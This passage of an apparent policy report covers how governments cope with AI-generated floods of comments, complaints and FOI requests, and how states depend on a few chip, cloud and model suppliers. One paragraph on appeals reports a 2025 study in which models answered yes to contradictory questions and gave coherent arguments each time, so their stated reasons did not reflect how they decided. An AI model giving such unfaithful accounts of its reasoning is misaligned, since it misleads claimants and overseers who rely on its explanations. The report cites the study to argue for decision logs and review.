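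The bill as introduced would deal better with the comments of 2017 than with those of today. It defines a mass comment as one of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from an organised campaign. An agency could easily apply this definition to copies, but if a model gave each supporter a different argument for the same position, staff would have to read the letters to decide whether they were still identical in substance. A check for human submitters would stop automated posting but not people who paste in a chatbot's text. The bill does preserve the principle that comments are not votes, since it says that nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments.

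### Votes on short statements

Governments can also ask for the public's views in ways that produce less text. In 2015, Taiwan's government used Polis, an open-source tool, to consult people about regulating Uber. Polis shows participants short statements by other participants. They can agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group tends to support.

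Polis scores a statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplying the shares together. For example, a council might consult 1,000 residents about a bypass and find that they fall into one group of 900 and another of 100. If 90% of the large group but only 10% of the small group agree that the council should build it, a simple count gives 82% support, while the Polis score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 70% of each group agree that lorries should avoid the school at opening time, that statement scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The council learns that it could act on the lorries at once, which it might not have learned from 1,000 letters about the bypass.

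The multiplication also gives some protection against floods of fake accounts. Thousands of accounts that vote like the large group can raise that group's agreement to 100% at most, which would raise the bypass's score to only 0.1. But fake accounts with a different voting pattern might form a third group and lower the score of every statement by disagreeing with everything. An AI agent can click "agree" even more easily than it can write a letter, so a council would still need some way to tell who is voting.

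Polis has other weaknesses. Participants select themselves, as in an ordinary consultation, and organisers decide which statements to accept. Statements that everybody supports may be too vague to act on. A short statement also has no room for the engineer's test results, so an American agency could use Polis to find out what people care about but would still have to take written comments.

### Randomly selected panels

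A citizens' panel avoids the problem of volume almost entirely, because nobody can gain a seat by submitting more comments. Organisers invite people at random, choose a group from those who accept that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region, and pay for them to meet over several weekends. Members question experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, with 99 members and a chair, recommended loosening the country's ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

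Random invitations do not produce a random panel, because most people decline. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, fewer than 2,000 people said they could take part, and 108 did. Organisers can correct for age or education, but it is harder to correct for willingness to give up several weekends to discuss policy. They also choose the experts and frame the question. Panels cost too much for the hundreds of routine rules that agencies issue, and governments can ignore their recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them.

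A citizens' panel may also receive more submissions than it can read. The Irish Citizens' Assembly invited written submissions on abortion and received about 13,000, far more than its members could have read in the five weekends they spent on the subject.

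## How governments respond and who bears the cost

An office that receives more submissions than it can read has to take in fewer, read them faster or make people wait. Delays usually come first because they require no decision. The Welsh ombudsman's staff now queue new cases, according to Haines, and an investigation takes 53 weeks on average. To deal with a 10% rise in complaints, the office asked for a 2.4% budget increase, on top of 3% to cover rising pay and prices.

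Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 suspected cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with a small measure such as advice on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups. Friction and lower benefits reduce demand, while redesign and AI processing let an office handle more cases.

| Response | Speed | Example | What it fixes | Whom it shuts out |
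|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Often days or weeks | Japan blocked some internet addresses from commenting on its energy plan | The number of submissions | People short of money, time or digital skills |
| Cut the benefit | Usually needs a new law | American welfare reforms of the 1990s | The budget, and some of the reason to apply | People who lose all or part of an entitlement |
| Redesign the service | Years, for anything large | South Korea added a way to check that court case numbers are real | The number of submissions and the work each one takes | People without a digital identity, or whose case does not fit the form |
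| Use AI in processing | Fairly fast for a single step | Brazil looks for AI-generated medical certificates in disability claims | Staff time | People whose case the software misreads |

Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, added friction in 14 and turned to redesign in 13. Schmitz and colleagues don't count cuts in benefits, and their American example predates chatbots.

### Fees, caps and real names

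Australia came close to restricting freedom of information requests by law. In September 2025 its government introduced a bill that would have allowed application fees, required applicants to give their full names and let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. Region (2025) reported that the health minister, Mark Butler, said the government was "inundated by anonymous requests" and that he was sure many came from AI or bots.

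The evidence for this was thin. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, part of a committee report on the bill, records that requests rose by 25% in 2024–25, to 43,456. Some agencies had received long, confusing requests written with AI, but the law does not require agencies to count these. The online safety regulator had the largest rise, 2,288% in 2023–24. Many of its requests came from a campaign to divert its resources, and most came through one website.

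The fee would have been about A$50, with an exemption for people requesting their own personal information. Those requests make up 74% of the total, so the fee would have applied to roughly 11,300 requests a year and raised about A$565,000. Public servants spent more than a million hours on requests in 2023–24, so the fee would have covered less than 60 cents per hour of work. It could have saved much money only by discouraging requests.

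The fee would have deterred some people more than others. The Australian Lawyers Alliance told the committee that hostile governments and big businesses would simply pay it. A small news outlet that files 100 requests a year would have owed A$5,000. The bill allowed waivers for hardship, but applicants would have had to fill in another form to request one. The 40-hour cap was also tighter than it sounds, because a million hours spread over about 35,000 requests is already an average of about 29 hours each.

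Australia's lower house passed the freedom of information bill in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). The opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups had all objected to it (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026).

Government information can also become harder to obtain without a vote. British central government can refuse a freedom of information request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which is 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. The News Media Association, a publishers' group, estimates that the limit would be about £1,097 if it had kept up with inflation, which means it has fallen by 45% in real terms in two decades, according to Press Gazette's *Publishers warn reduced FOI cost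 limit would put public-interest information 'beyond scrutiny'*. The government was reportedly considering lowering the limit further, and the association warned that this would exclude the most significant requests, such as those about large contracts.

Limits on how many applications each person can submit do less damage when a few people send far more than everyone else. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI tools had helped some researchers submit more than 40 grant applications in one round, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI*. The NIH now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher. It said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that relatively few applications come from people who average more than six, so the cap leaves most researchers unaffected.

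British public bodies have more trouble with long complaints. Some ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints or the size of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A limit prevents a 20-page letter about a missed bin collection, but it is harder on someone whose complaint about her mother's care covers three years, unless staff can ask her for more detail.

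### Cheaper prizes and better forms

Cutting a benefit saves money but may not discourage many applications once AI has made applying almost free. If the government halves the £200 refund, a claim with a 10% chance of success is still worth £10 on average, far more than the 12p it costs to have an AI agent file it. The refund would have to fall below £1.20 before the claim was worth less than it cost to file.

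Fines for unsuccessful claims would deter weak claims more effectively. With a £30 fine, the same claim has a 10% chance of winning £200 and a 90% chance of losing £30, so she would lose £7 on average. Someone with an even chance would still gain £85 on average. But someone without £30 to spare may be unable to take the risk, however good her claim is.

Redesigning a process can reduce an agency's work without turning people away. A form with separate boxes for the date, the problem and the remedy makes it harder to submit 20 pages of legal argument. As TNO suggests, the government can also pay some benefits automatically to people it already knows are eligible. This eliminates the application and reaches people who would never have applied, but it requires reliable, compatible records. Schmitz and colleagues warn that large redesigns can take years or decades, and all 13 redesigns they found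 were small.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends arranging services so that one person's request also helps others. On its website WhatDoTheyKnow, people make freedom of information requests in public, and anyone who wants the same information later can read the answer instead of asking again. This would not help with a benefit claim, where each person needs a separate decision.

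If an agency still has to turn people away, mySociety wants it to choose its criteria openly. The British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among some applicants whose scores pass a cutoff. With a lottery, applicants have no reason to lengthen an application that is already good enough, and staff don't have to make fine distinctions between polished texts.

### What a fraud filter costs

Screening out fraudulent comments excludes some genuine people, though it looks fairer than charging everyone to comment. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent comments but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would miss 100 fraudulent comments and reject 160 genuine ones.

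The agency can make the detector stricter or more lenient, but it has to accept more of one error to get less of the other. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

| Setting | Fraud caught | Genuine comments flagged | Fraudulent comments missed | Genuine citizens rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 400 | 40 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 100 | 160 |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 20 | 800 |

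How strictly a government should filter public comments depends on how it will use them. An American agency looking for useful facts can tolerate 100 fraudulent comments more easily than the loss of one engineer's letter about a faulty valve. But if politicians are going to count the comments, admitting the 100 fraudulent ones matters more than losing the letter.

The results also depend on how common fraud is. If only 100 of the 10,000 comments were fraudulent, the middle setting would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 198 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent.

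The errors may also fall unevenly. Suppose 800 of the 8,000 genuine commenters write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 1.1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still about 2%, but second-language writers receive about half of the wrongful rejections despite being a tenth of genuine commenters.

An agency would do much worse if it used an AI-text detector to find fraud. *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), advice to universities from the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, cites Legal Ombudsman research in which more than half of surveyed complainants said they had used AI. If half of the 8,000 genuine commenters had also used it, a detector that caught 95% of AI text would flag 3,800 honest people. It would also miss fraudulent comments written without AI.

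An agency can more safely use any detector to decide which senders to contact, but a failure to reply does not prove fraud. When Southern California's air regulator wrote to 172 supposed senders about the gas-heater emails, only five replied. An agency that discarded every comment whose sender did not reply could still lose most of the 160 genuine ones.

### Proving that a person is behind a comment

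An agency can check who sent a submission instead of inspecting its text. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that an identity check has to be combined with a limit on submissions, because the check stops people from getting round the limit by opening more accounts but doesn't restrict how much a verified person can send. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services, partly because it would let agencies fill in details they already hold.

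A check on legal identity tells the agency who is speaking, which could deter a tenant from criticising her landlord or an official from exposing her employer. Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, are meant to avoid this. They would work roughly as follows:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that a woman is a real person who has not already received a credential, and puts one on her phone.
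2. When she comments on a bypass, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The phone also creates a pseudonym that stays the same throughout this consultation and differs everywhere else. If she comments twice, the council can tell that both comments came from one person, but not who she is or what she has said elsewhere.

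In a well-designed system, the issuer and the council could not identify her even by comparing their records. Such a system could have met part of the Australian government's concern about anonymous requests, because an agency could have limited how many requests each person made without learning a whistleblower's name.

A valid credential shows that it was issued to a real person, but not that she wrote or even read the comment. She could also lend or sell the credential to a campaign. Someone without documents or a suitable phone might not be able to get one, so the council would still need to accept comments on paper. If the consultation is only for local residents, the system must also prove that she lives in the area without revealing her address.

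Neither an identity check nor a personhood credential makes a letter shorter. All 20,000 sincere residents would pass, along with any 200-page attachments.

### AI on the official's side of the desk

Many public bodies are therefore trying to read letters faster. An AI system can help them at five points between receiving a letter and answering it.

At intake, software checks whether a submission is complete and appears authentic, as in Brazil's search for fake medical certificates. An error in these checks can delay or stop a disability claim before an official has considered it.

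Agencies next have to sort the comments, and some use AI to do it. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The law does not treat comments as votes, so sentiment is an odd thing to measure. The engineer's letter about the valve would count as one more comment against the rule, even though it could be the one that requires a change. If an agency's software causes it to overlook such a point, a court may overturn the rule.

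Sorting submissions by argument is more useful, especially for repetitive campaigns. In 2026 the operators of a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease asked their supporters for help. The council received 3,682 submissions, when its previous record was 800, and the operators boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* uses the case to argue for tools that, like Polis, look for agreement between different groups instead of counting letters. But the submissions averaged only 94 words, and at 240 words a minute one person could read them all in 24 hours, or about three working days. Recording and answering them would take longer.

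A third response is to use AI to summarize public comments. In 2025 the British government tested its Consult tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes, officials corrected the list, and the tool then assigned the responses to themes. Officials also read every response themselves. Their assignments matched the tool's most of the time, and the differences had little effect on how the themes ranked.

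This is encouraging for a government that wants to know the most common concerns, but less reassuring about rare ones, because a tool can rank the themes correctly and still omit the comment from the one resident who mentioned the school crossing. A better test for rare concerns would be to plant some unusual but important comments among the 2,000 and count how many reach the officials.

The fourth step, still a draft, is the US Department of Homeland Security's plan to use AI to identify and black out sensitive passages in requested records before release, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The department received more than a million records requests in its 2025 fiscal year and ended it with 245,572 pending. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects that agencies already black out too much and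 that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. Requesters would find this hard to challenge because they cannot see what has been blacked out.

In most cases an official makes the final decision to approve the draft, though Schmitz and colleagues note that some countries already let AI handle routine cases on its own.

Small losses at each step add up. If intake, sorting, summary and drafting each preserve an unusual point in a letter 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the point reaches the official deciding the case only 81% of the time. The official can read the original letter, but doing so for every case would use up most of the time saved.

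### What someone needs in order to appeal

Suppose a council uses AI to assess applications for help with rent and refuses one. To appeal, the applicant needs to know which facts the council relied on, which rule it applied and why it thought the rule fitted her case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe three ways she can lose this information.

The reasons a model gives in a refusal letter may not be the ones that produced the refusal. In a 2025 study, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Human officials also invent reasons after the fact, but a tribunal can question them under oath and check their answers against other evidence, whereas there is no reliable way to cross-examine a model.

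*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models with older AI tools built for one task. If an older tool gives a risk score, a researcher can change one input at a time and see how the score changes. This also works when a general-purpose model answers yes or no, but it works much less well when the model writes a three-page assessment, because two versions can differ in many ways and there may be no agreed standard for which is better.

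The number of decisions can also make it impractical to review each one. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take about 300 full-time staff. The agency could check a random 1,000 instead. If 2% of its decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about 20 errors and give a fair estimate of the error rate. But nearly 20,000 other people would still have the wrong decision and might not know it.

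Trade secrecy can also prevent inspectors from examining the model, its training data or its instructions. Courts have disagreed about how much this secrecy matters. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. A year later, a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that secret scoring software denied them a fair chance to challenge their evaluations. Neither case involved general-purpose AI, but secrecy could also make it harder for a benefit claimant to challenge a decision made with such a system.

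### Decision logs, human sign-off and safety levels

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to keep a decision log for each case. It would record the information the system received, the versions of the model and its instructions, the sources it retrieved, the tools it used, its intermediate results and how uncertain it was. A reviewer could then run the rent application again with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and see whether the answer changed. This test works even if the model's explanation of its decision is inaccurate. It requires continued access to the same version of the model, and several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

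Many agencies are not ready to do this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies. Few of the agencies had logging or oversight rules for AI. Data-protection and security units typically checked a project when it started or changed, and mostly stopped after approving it. The interviews show how a system could drift for months without anyone being responsible for noticing, though six interviews cannot represent a whole country.

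Human sign-off helps only if the reviewer has time to disagree. An official who has to approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI weakens this safeguard further because it does the analysis itself and presents it persuasively. They recommend pausing operational use of the technology in policing until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

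Agencies could test whether officials catch errors in the AI drafts they sign off on. Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images to check that security staff are paying attention, and a benefits office could similarly add known errors to some drafts before an official reviews them. If the official approves most of the drafts with added errors, the sign-off is a weak safeguard. The office would have to remove the test drafts before they affected anyone.

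Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also propose Institutional Safety Levels, which would make safeguards stricter as AI takes on more consequential work. They borrow the idea from AI developers, some of which promise stronger precautions when their models reach certain capabilities. For example, a court might let AI draft internal research memos under light rules. If it used AI for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each recommendation and provide a way to appeal. Systems that draft legally binding text would need an outside audit or permission in advance.

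In the proposal, capability triggers these levels, but the example depends on use. The same model can write the memo and recommend bail, so a capability test would not distinguish the two tasks. Classifying uses is simpler, but someone has to decide how each use is classified. Homeland Security has classed its own planned redaction tool as not high-impact, which exempts it from stricter risk-management requirements. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want the public to help set the thresholds, which would be a useful check if public input also covered how agencies apply them.

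### Will institutions adapt by themselves?

The case for letting institutions adapt on their own draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. On this view, many small adjustments will work better than one central plan. For example, one British MP's office has stopped replying to campaigns that let people send a ready-made email with one click, a change that needed no national strategy and lets its staff concentrate on individual letters.

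Past surges support part of this argument. Agencies survived millions of copied comments, and Schmitz and colleagues think a severe operational collapse is unlikely now. They expect friction to keep most services running. But they also expect governments to rely on it for the wrong reason, which is that they often have no other response available once a surge has begun. Authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed consultation responses in batches. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear some agencies will go further and stop answering whole classes of request.

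So far, governments have used AI tools more often than they have added friction, which counts somewhat against this prediction. But most of those tools handle only one step of the process and may not be enough if demand keeps growing.

Hayek's argument is also weaker for public services than for markets. A shop that makes buying difficult has a reason to change because it loses customers to its competitors. If a council introduces a form that makes complaining difficult, it receives fewer complaints, and residents cannot take theirs to another council. Managers may conclude that the form is a success because their figures do not include the people it put off.

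Political opposition can correct this, as it did in Australia. But publishers, lawyers and campaign groups led much of that opposition, and they knew what they would lose. People who give up halfway through a benefit claim rarely have such organisations to represent them. An agency that introduces a fee or a harder form could at least survey eligible people before and after to learn who has stopped applying, and the law could make the measure expire unless the agency publishes the results.

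## Dependence on a few suppliers of computing and models

A council that uses AI to sort, summarise and answer its letters can handle more of them, but it then relies on companies it does not control. The model runs in one company's data centre, on chips that another company designed and a third one made. If the service stops, letters will pile up again, and the council may have since cut the staff who used to read them.

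The service might stop by accident for every customer at once, or somebody might use it as leverage by withholding it or threatening to. These dangers need different remedies. A second supplier from the same country protects a council if the first breaks down, but not if that country's government cuts off both.

### How SWIFT became a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how commercial networks give governments this kind of leverage. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and large operators have lower costs, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for business reasons, and governments later find they can use them against other countries.

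One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York bank was building. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

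A hub lets a government watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records. SWIFT found it especially hard to refuse because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. A government can also shut others out of a hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. Iran made reconnecting them a priority in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

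To use a hub in this way, a government needs legal or physical control over it and institutions that can exercise that control. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have acted alone in 2012. But when the United States threatened sanctions again in 2018, SWIFT disconnected major Iranian banks, even though it is based in Europe and the EU objected.

AI resembles SWIFT only in part. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a council loses nothing if a neighbouring council uses a different chatbot. AI has few suppliers mainly because chips, data centres and training are so expensive. A country that loses access to one model can therefore switch to another, unless all the good alternatives are subject to the same government. Iran's banks could not switch when they lost access to SWIFT.

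### Chips and the machines that make them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify three choke points in AI: chips, cloud computing and access to models. A choke point is a component that many users depend on and few suppliers control, so whoever controls access to it has leverage over the users.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large models. In December 2024 the European Commission concluded that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in the world market for data-centre graphics chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

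Governments control this trade through export licences. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Dutch government has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there. Export controls can also affect friendly countries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that gave 18 allies almost free access to advanced chips and limited sales to most other countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. It dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. A Polish company planning a data centre in January would have had to allow for a limit that no longer applied by June. The department later relaxed its terms for China as well, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of one powerful Nvidia chip case by case.

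Export controls on chips take a long time to hurt existing users. Chips already in a data centre keep working, so a country that lost its supply of new ones could go on using AI for years, though it would fall behind as demand grew and the chips aged. Countries that supply chips also depend on other countries for materials. In October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and then suspended them for a year after talks with the United States.

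### Cloud computing

Most public bodies rent computing instead of buying chips. The best official figures on this market come from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) gives these shares for 2024, as ranges, for the UK and the European Economic Area combined:

| Supplier | Basic computing and storage | Tools for building and running software |
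|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change supplier in a year. To switch, they would have to pay fees to move their data, rebuild software that relies on one company's features, and retrain staff. Microsoft and Amazon have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority calculates that if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

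As of mid-2025, AI had contributed little to this dependence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider, although it expected that role to grow. A council that adds an AI assistant to its cloud contract is mostly deepening its existing dependence on that supplier.

A cloud company can suspend a customer's account within minutes, slow the service, refuse extra capacity or raise the price. Its government may be able to order it to do any of these. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services the way it now imposes tariffs. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, replied that cutting off an ally would make little economic sense for the United States. Microsoft offers data centres in Britain,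 a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time, and a contractual promise to defend government customers in American courts.

The disconnected version is the most useful of these against a sudden cut-off, but it handles only some kinds of work. A data centre in Britain still belongs to an American company, which must obey American law. The legal promise could help a ministry win a case, but the ministry would have to manage without the service until a court acted.

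Milward also said that customers can add their own encryption, which would limit what a government could learn by watching. Encryption protects stored files better than it protects a letter that a model has to summarise, because the model normally needs readable text.

### Access to models

Competition authorities have published much less about market shares for models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution. Even if the individual shares are wrong, these three American companies probably had most of this market.

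A developer can refuse to serve a single account, a type of customer or a whole country. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would not serve any company majority-owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, such as China, even if the company operates elsewhere.

A developer can also give customers different versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricting access makes sense because a model that helps a hospital find security holes in its software could help a criminal find them too. But a private company then decides which hospitals get the more useful tool,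 and a health ministry that Anthropic turned down would have no obvious place to appeal.

Developers also retire old models. They rarely mean this as pressure, but it can leave a council unable to rerun a disputed decision on the version that made it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term "rentership" for the result, in which most countries can use frontier models but cannot train their own. They argue that reliance on any one of the three choke points is enough to threaten a state's sovereignty. This seems too strong, because the choke points differ in how quickly a loss of access does harm and how easily users can work around it. Losing chip supplies takes years to have a serious effect, but the chips are very hard to replace. A developer can withdraw a model the same day, but a council that had prepared for this could be using another one within a week.

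### When everyone's supplier fails at once

Suppose ten agencies each use an AI service that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. They could use ten independent suppliers or all share one.

| Share of the time when | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A given agency is down | 1% | 1% |
| At least one agency is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two agencies are down | 0.4% | 1% |
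| All ten are down | Practically never | 1% |

Average downtime is the same whether agencies share one supplier or use several. With one supplier, outages happen less often but affect every agency at once. This matters most when the agencies can stand in for one another. If one emergency call centre loses its system, its neighbours can take its calls, unless they have all lost theirs too.

In other cases sharing a supplier is better. Suppose a benefit claim needs information from all ten agencies to be approved. With ten independent suppliers, at least one agency would be down 9.6% of the time and the claim would have to wait, compared with 1% of the time if the agencies shared one supplier.

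On 20 October 2025 a fault in Virginia at a single supplier, Amazon Web Services, disrupted banks, messaging apps and the website of Britain's tax authority. Most of the people affected were far from Virginia, and many did not know that they depended on Amazon's systems there. According to Amazon, two automated programs that maintained the internet address of a database service conflicted and left the address blank. Other Amazon services relied on that database, and some did not recover fully until the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the fault began.

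Nine days later a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud. The Scottish Parliament suspended business when its electronic voting system stopped working, apparently because of the outage.

However, a run of failures does not always have a common cause. In November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, November 2026). Counting outages as evidence of dependence requires knowing which supplier failed and who was using it.

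### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The clearest recent case of leverage over a public institution's technology is a dispute involving the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The dispute was about Microsoft's email and office software, not AI, but the company also sells AI services to governments.

In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel, and the Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk severe civil and criminal penalties. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that this could affect Microsoft, a key technology partner of the court.

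*Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report from May, quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements could be true, because the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his account.

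Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, decided to cut Khan off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in the evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a news report. The company still said that it had never suspended services to the court. So it is unclear who disconnected the account, but both sides link the disconnection to the sanction. An American company could not safely have kept serving Khan without permission from its government.

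The court has since stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It moved to openDesk, a German office suite. But the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft expert comment* points out that the court also ran its evidence management system in partnership with Microsoft, and that this link might survive the move.

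On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer provide the court with money, goods or services unless an exemption or licence applies. The broadest licence, which lets much of the court's ordinary business continue, expires on 7 April 2027. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the goal as "crippling its ability to operate" and said he still hoped for a diplomatic solution, according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). This closely resembles the tactic Farrell and Newman described, in which a government threatens to close a hub unless its demands are met.

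The Treasury's notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), also lists a separate licence for telecommunications and enterprise software. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown, who thinks the United States was trying not to strengthen the European campaign for digital independence. If Harrell is right, fear of losing customers does restrain the use of this leverage, as Microsoft told MPs it would.

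Before the United States had sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, the court paid salaries months in advance in case it did. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is under sanctions, told reporters that he could not use Visa or Mastercard or order anything online through an American intermediary. Replacing the court's email system would not solve these problems.

Foreign sanctions are a small risk for an ordinary council, because foreign governments have little interest in local services such as bin collection. The risk is greater for bodies whose work can anger a powerful state, such as courts, competition regulators and tax authorities that deal with foreign companies.

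### The case for a few large suppliers

Large suppliers have advantages. The CMA found that they have lower average costs than small ones, and customers told the CMA that cloud companies offered quality and innovation. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026) adds that no company has a monopoly on cloud services, so even a concentrated market leaves customers some choice.

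Security may be the best argument for relying on a few large suppliers. A large cloud company can employ thousands of specialists and fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while a council with its own servers may have only a handful of technicians. In October 2020, criminals broke into the systems of Hackney council in London and encrypted about 440,000 files containing information on at least 280,000 residents.

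A foreign supplier can also protect a state's independence. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let public bodies keep data in commercial clouds. Amazon and Microsoft helped the government move important records to data centres abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles.

When a large supplier's security fails, the damage can be large. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the account of the US commerce secretary. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. A small organisation is usually safer with a good cloud company than running its own systems, but a country may still be unwise to put every agency with the same company.

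### What a second supplier buys

A second supplier protects an agency less from outages when both suppliers can fail from the same cause, as real suppliers usually can. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud that both use, an agency with both would lose the service for more than nine hours a year. Two models on one cloud give little protection against an outage of that cloud, and two clouds that depend on a third company's login system give little protection against an outage of that system.

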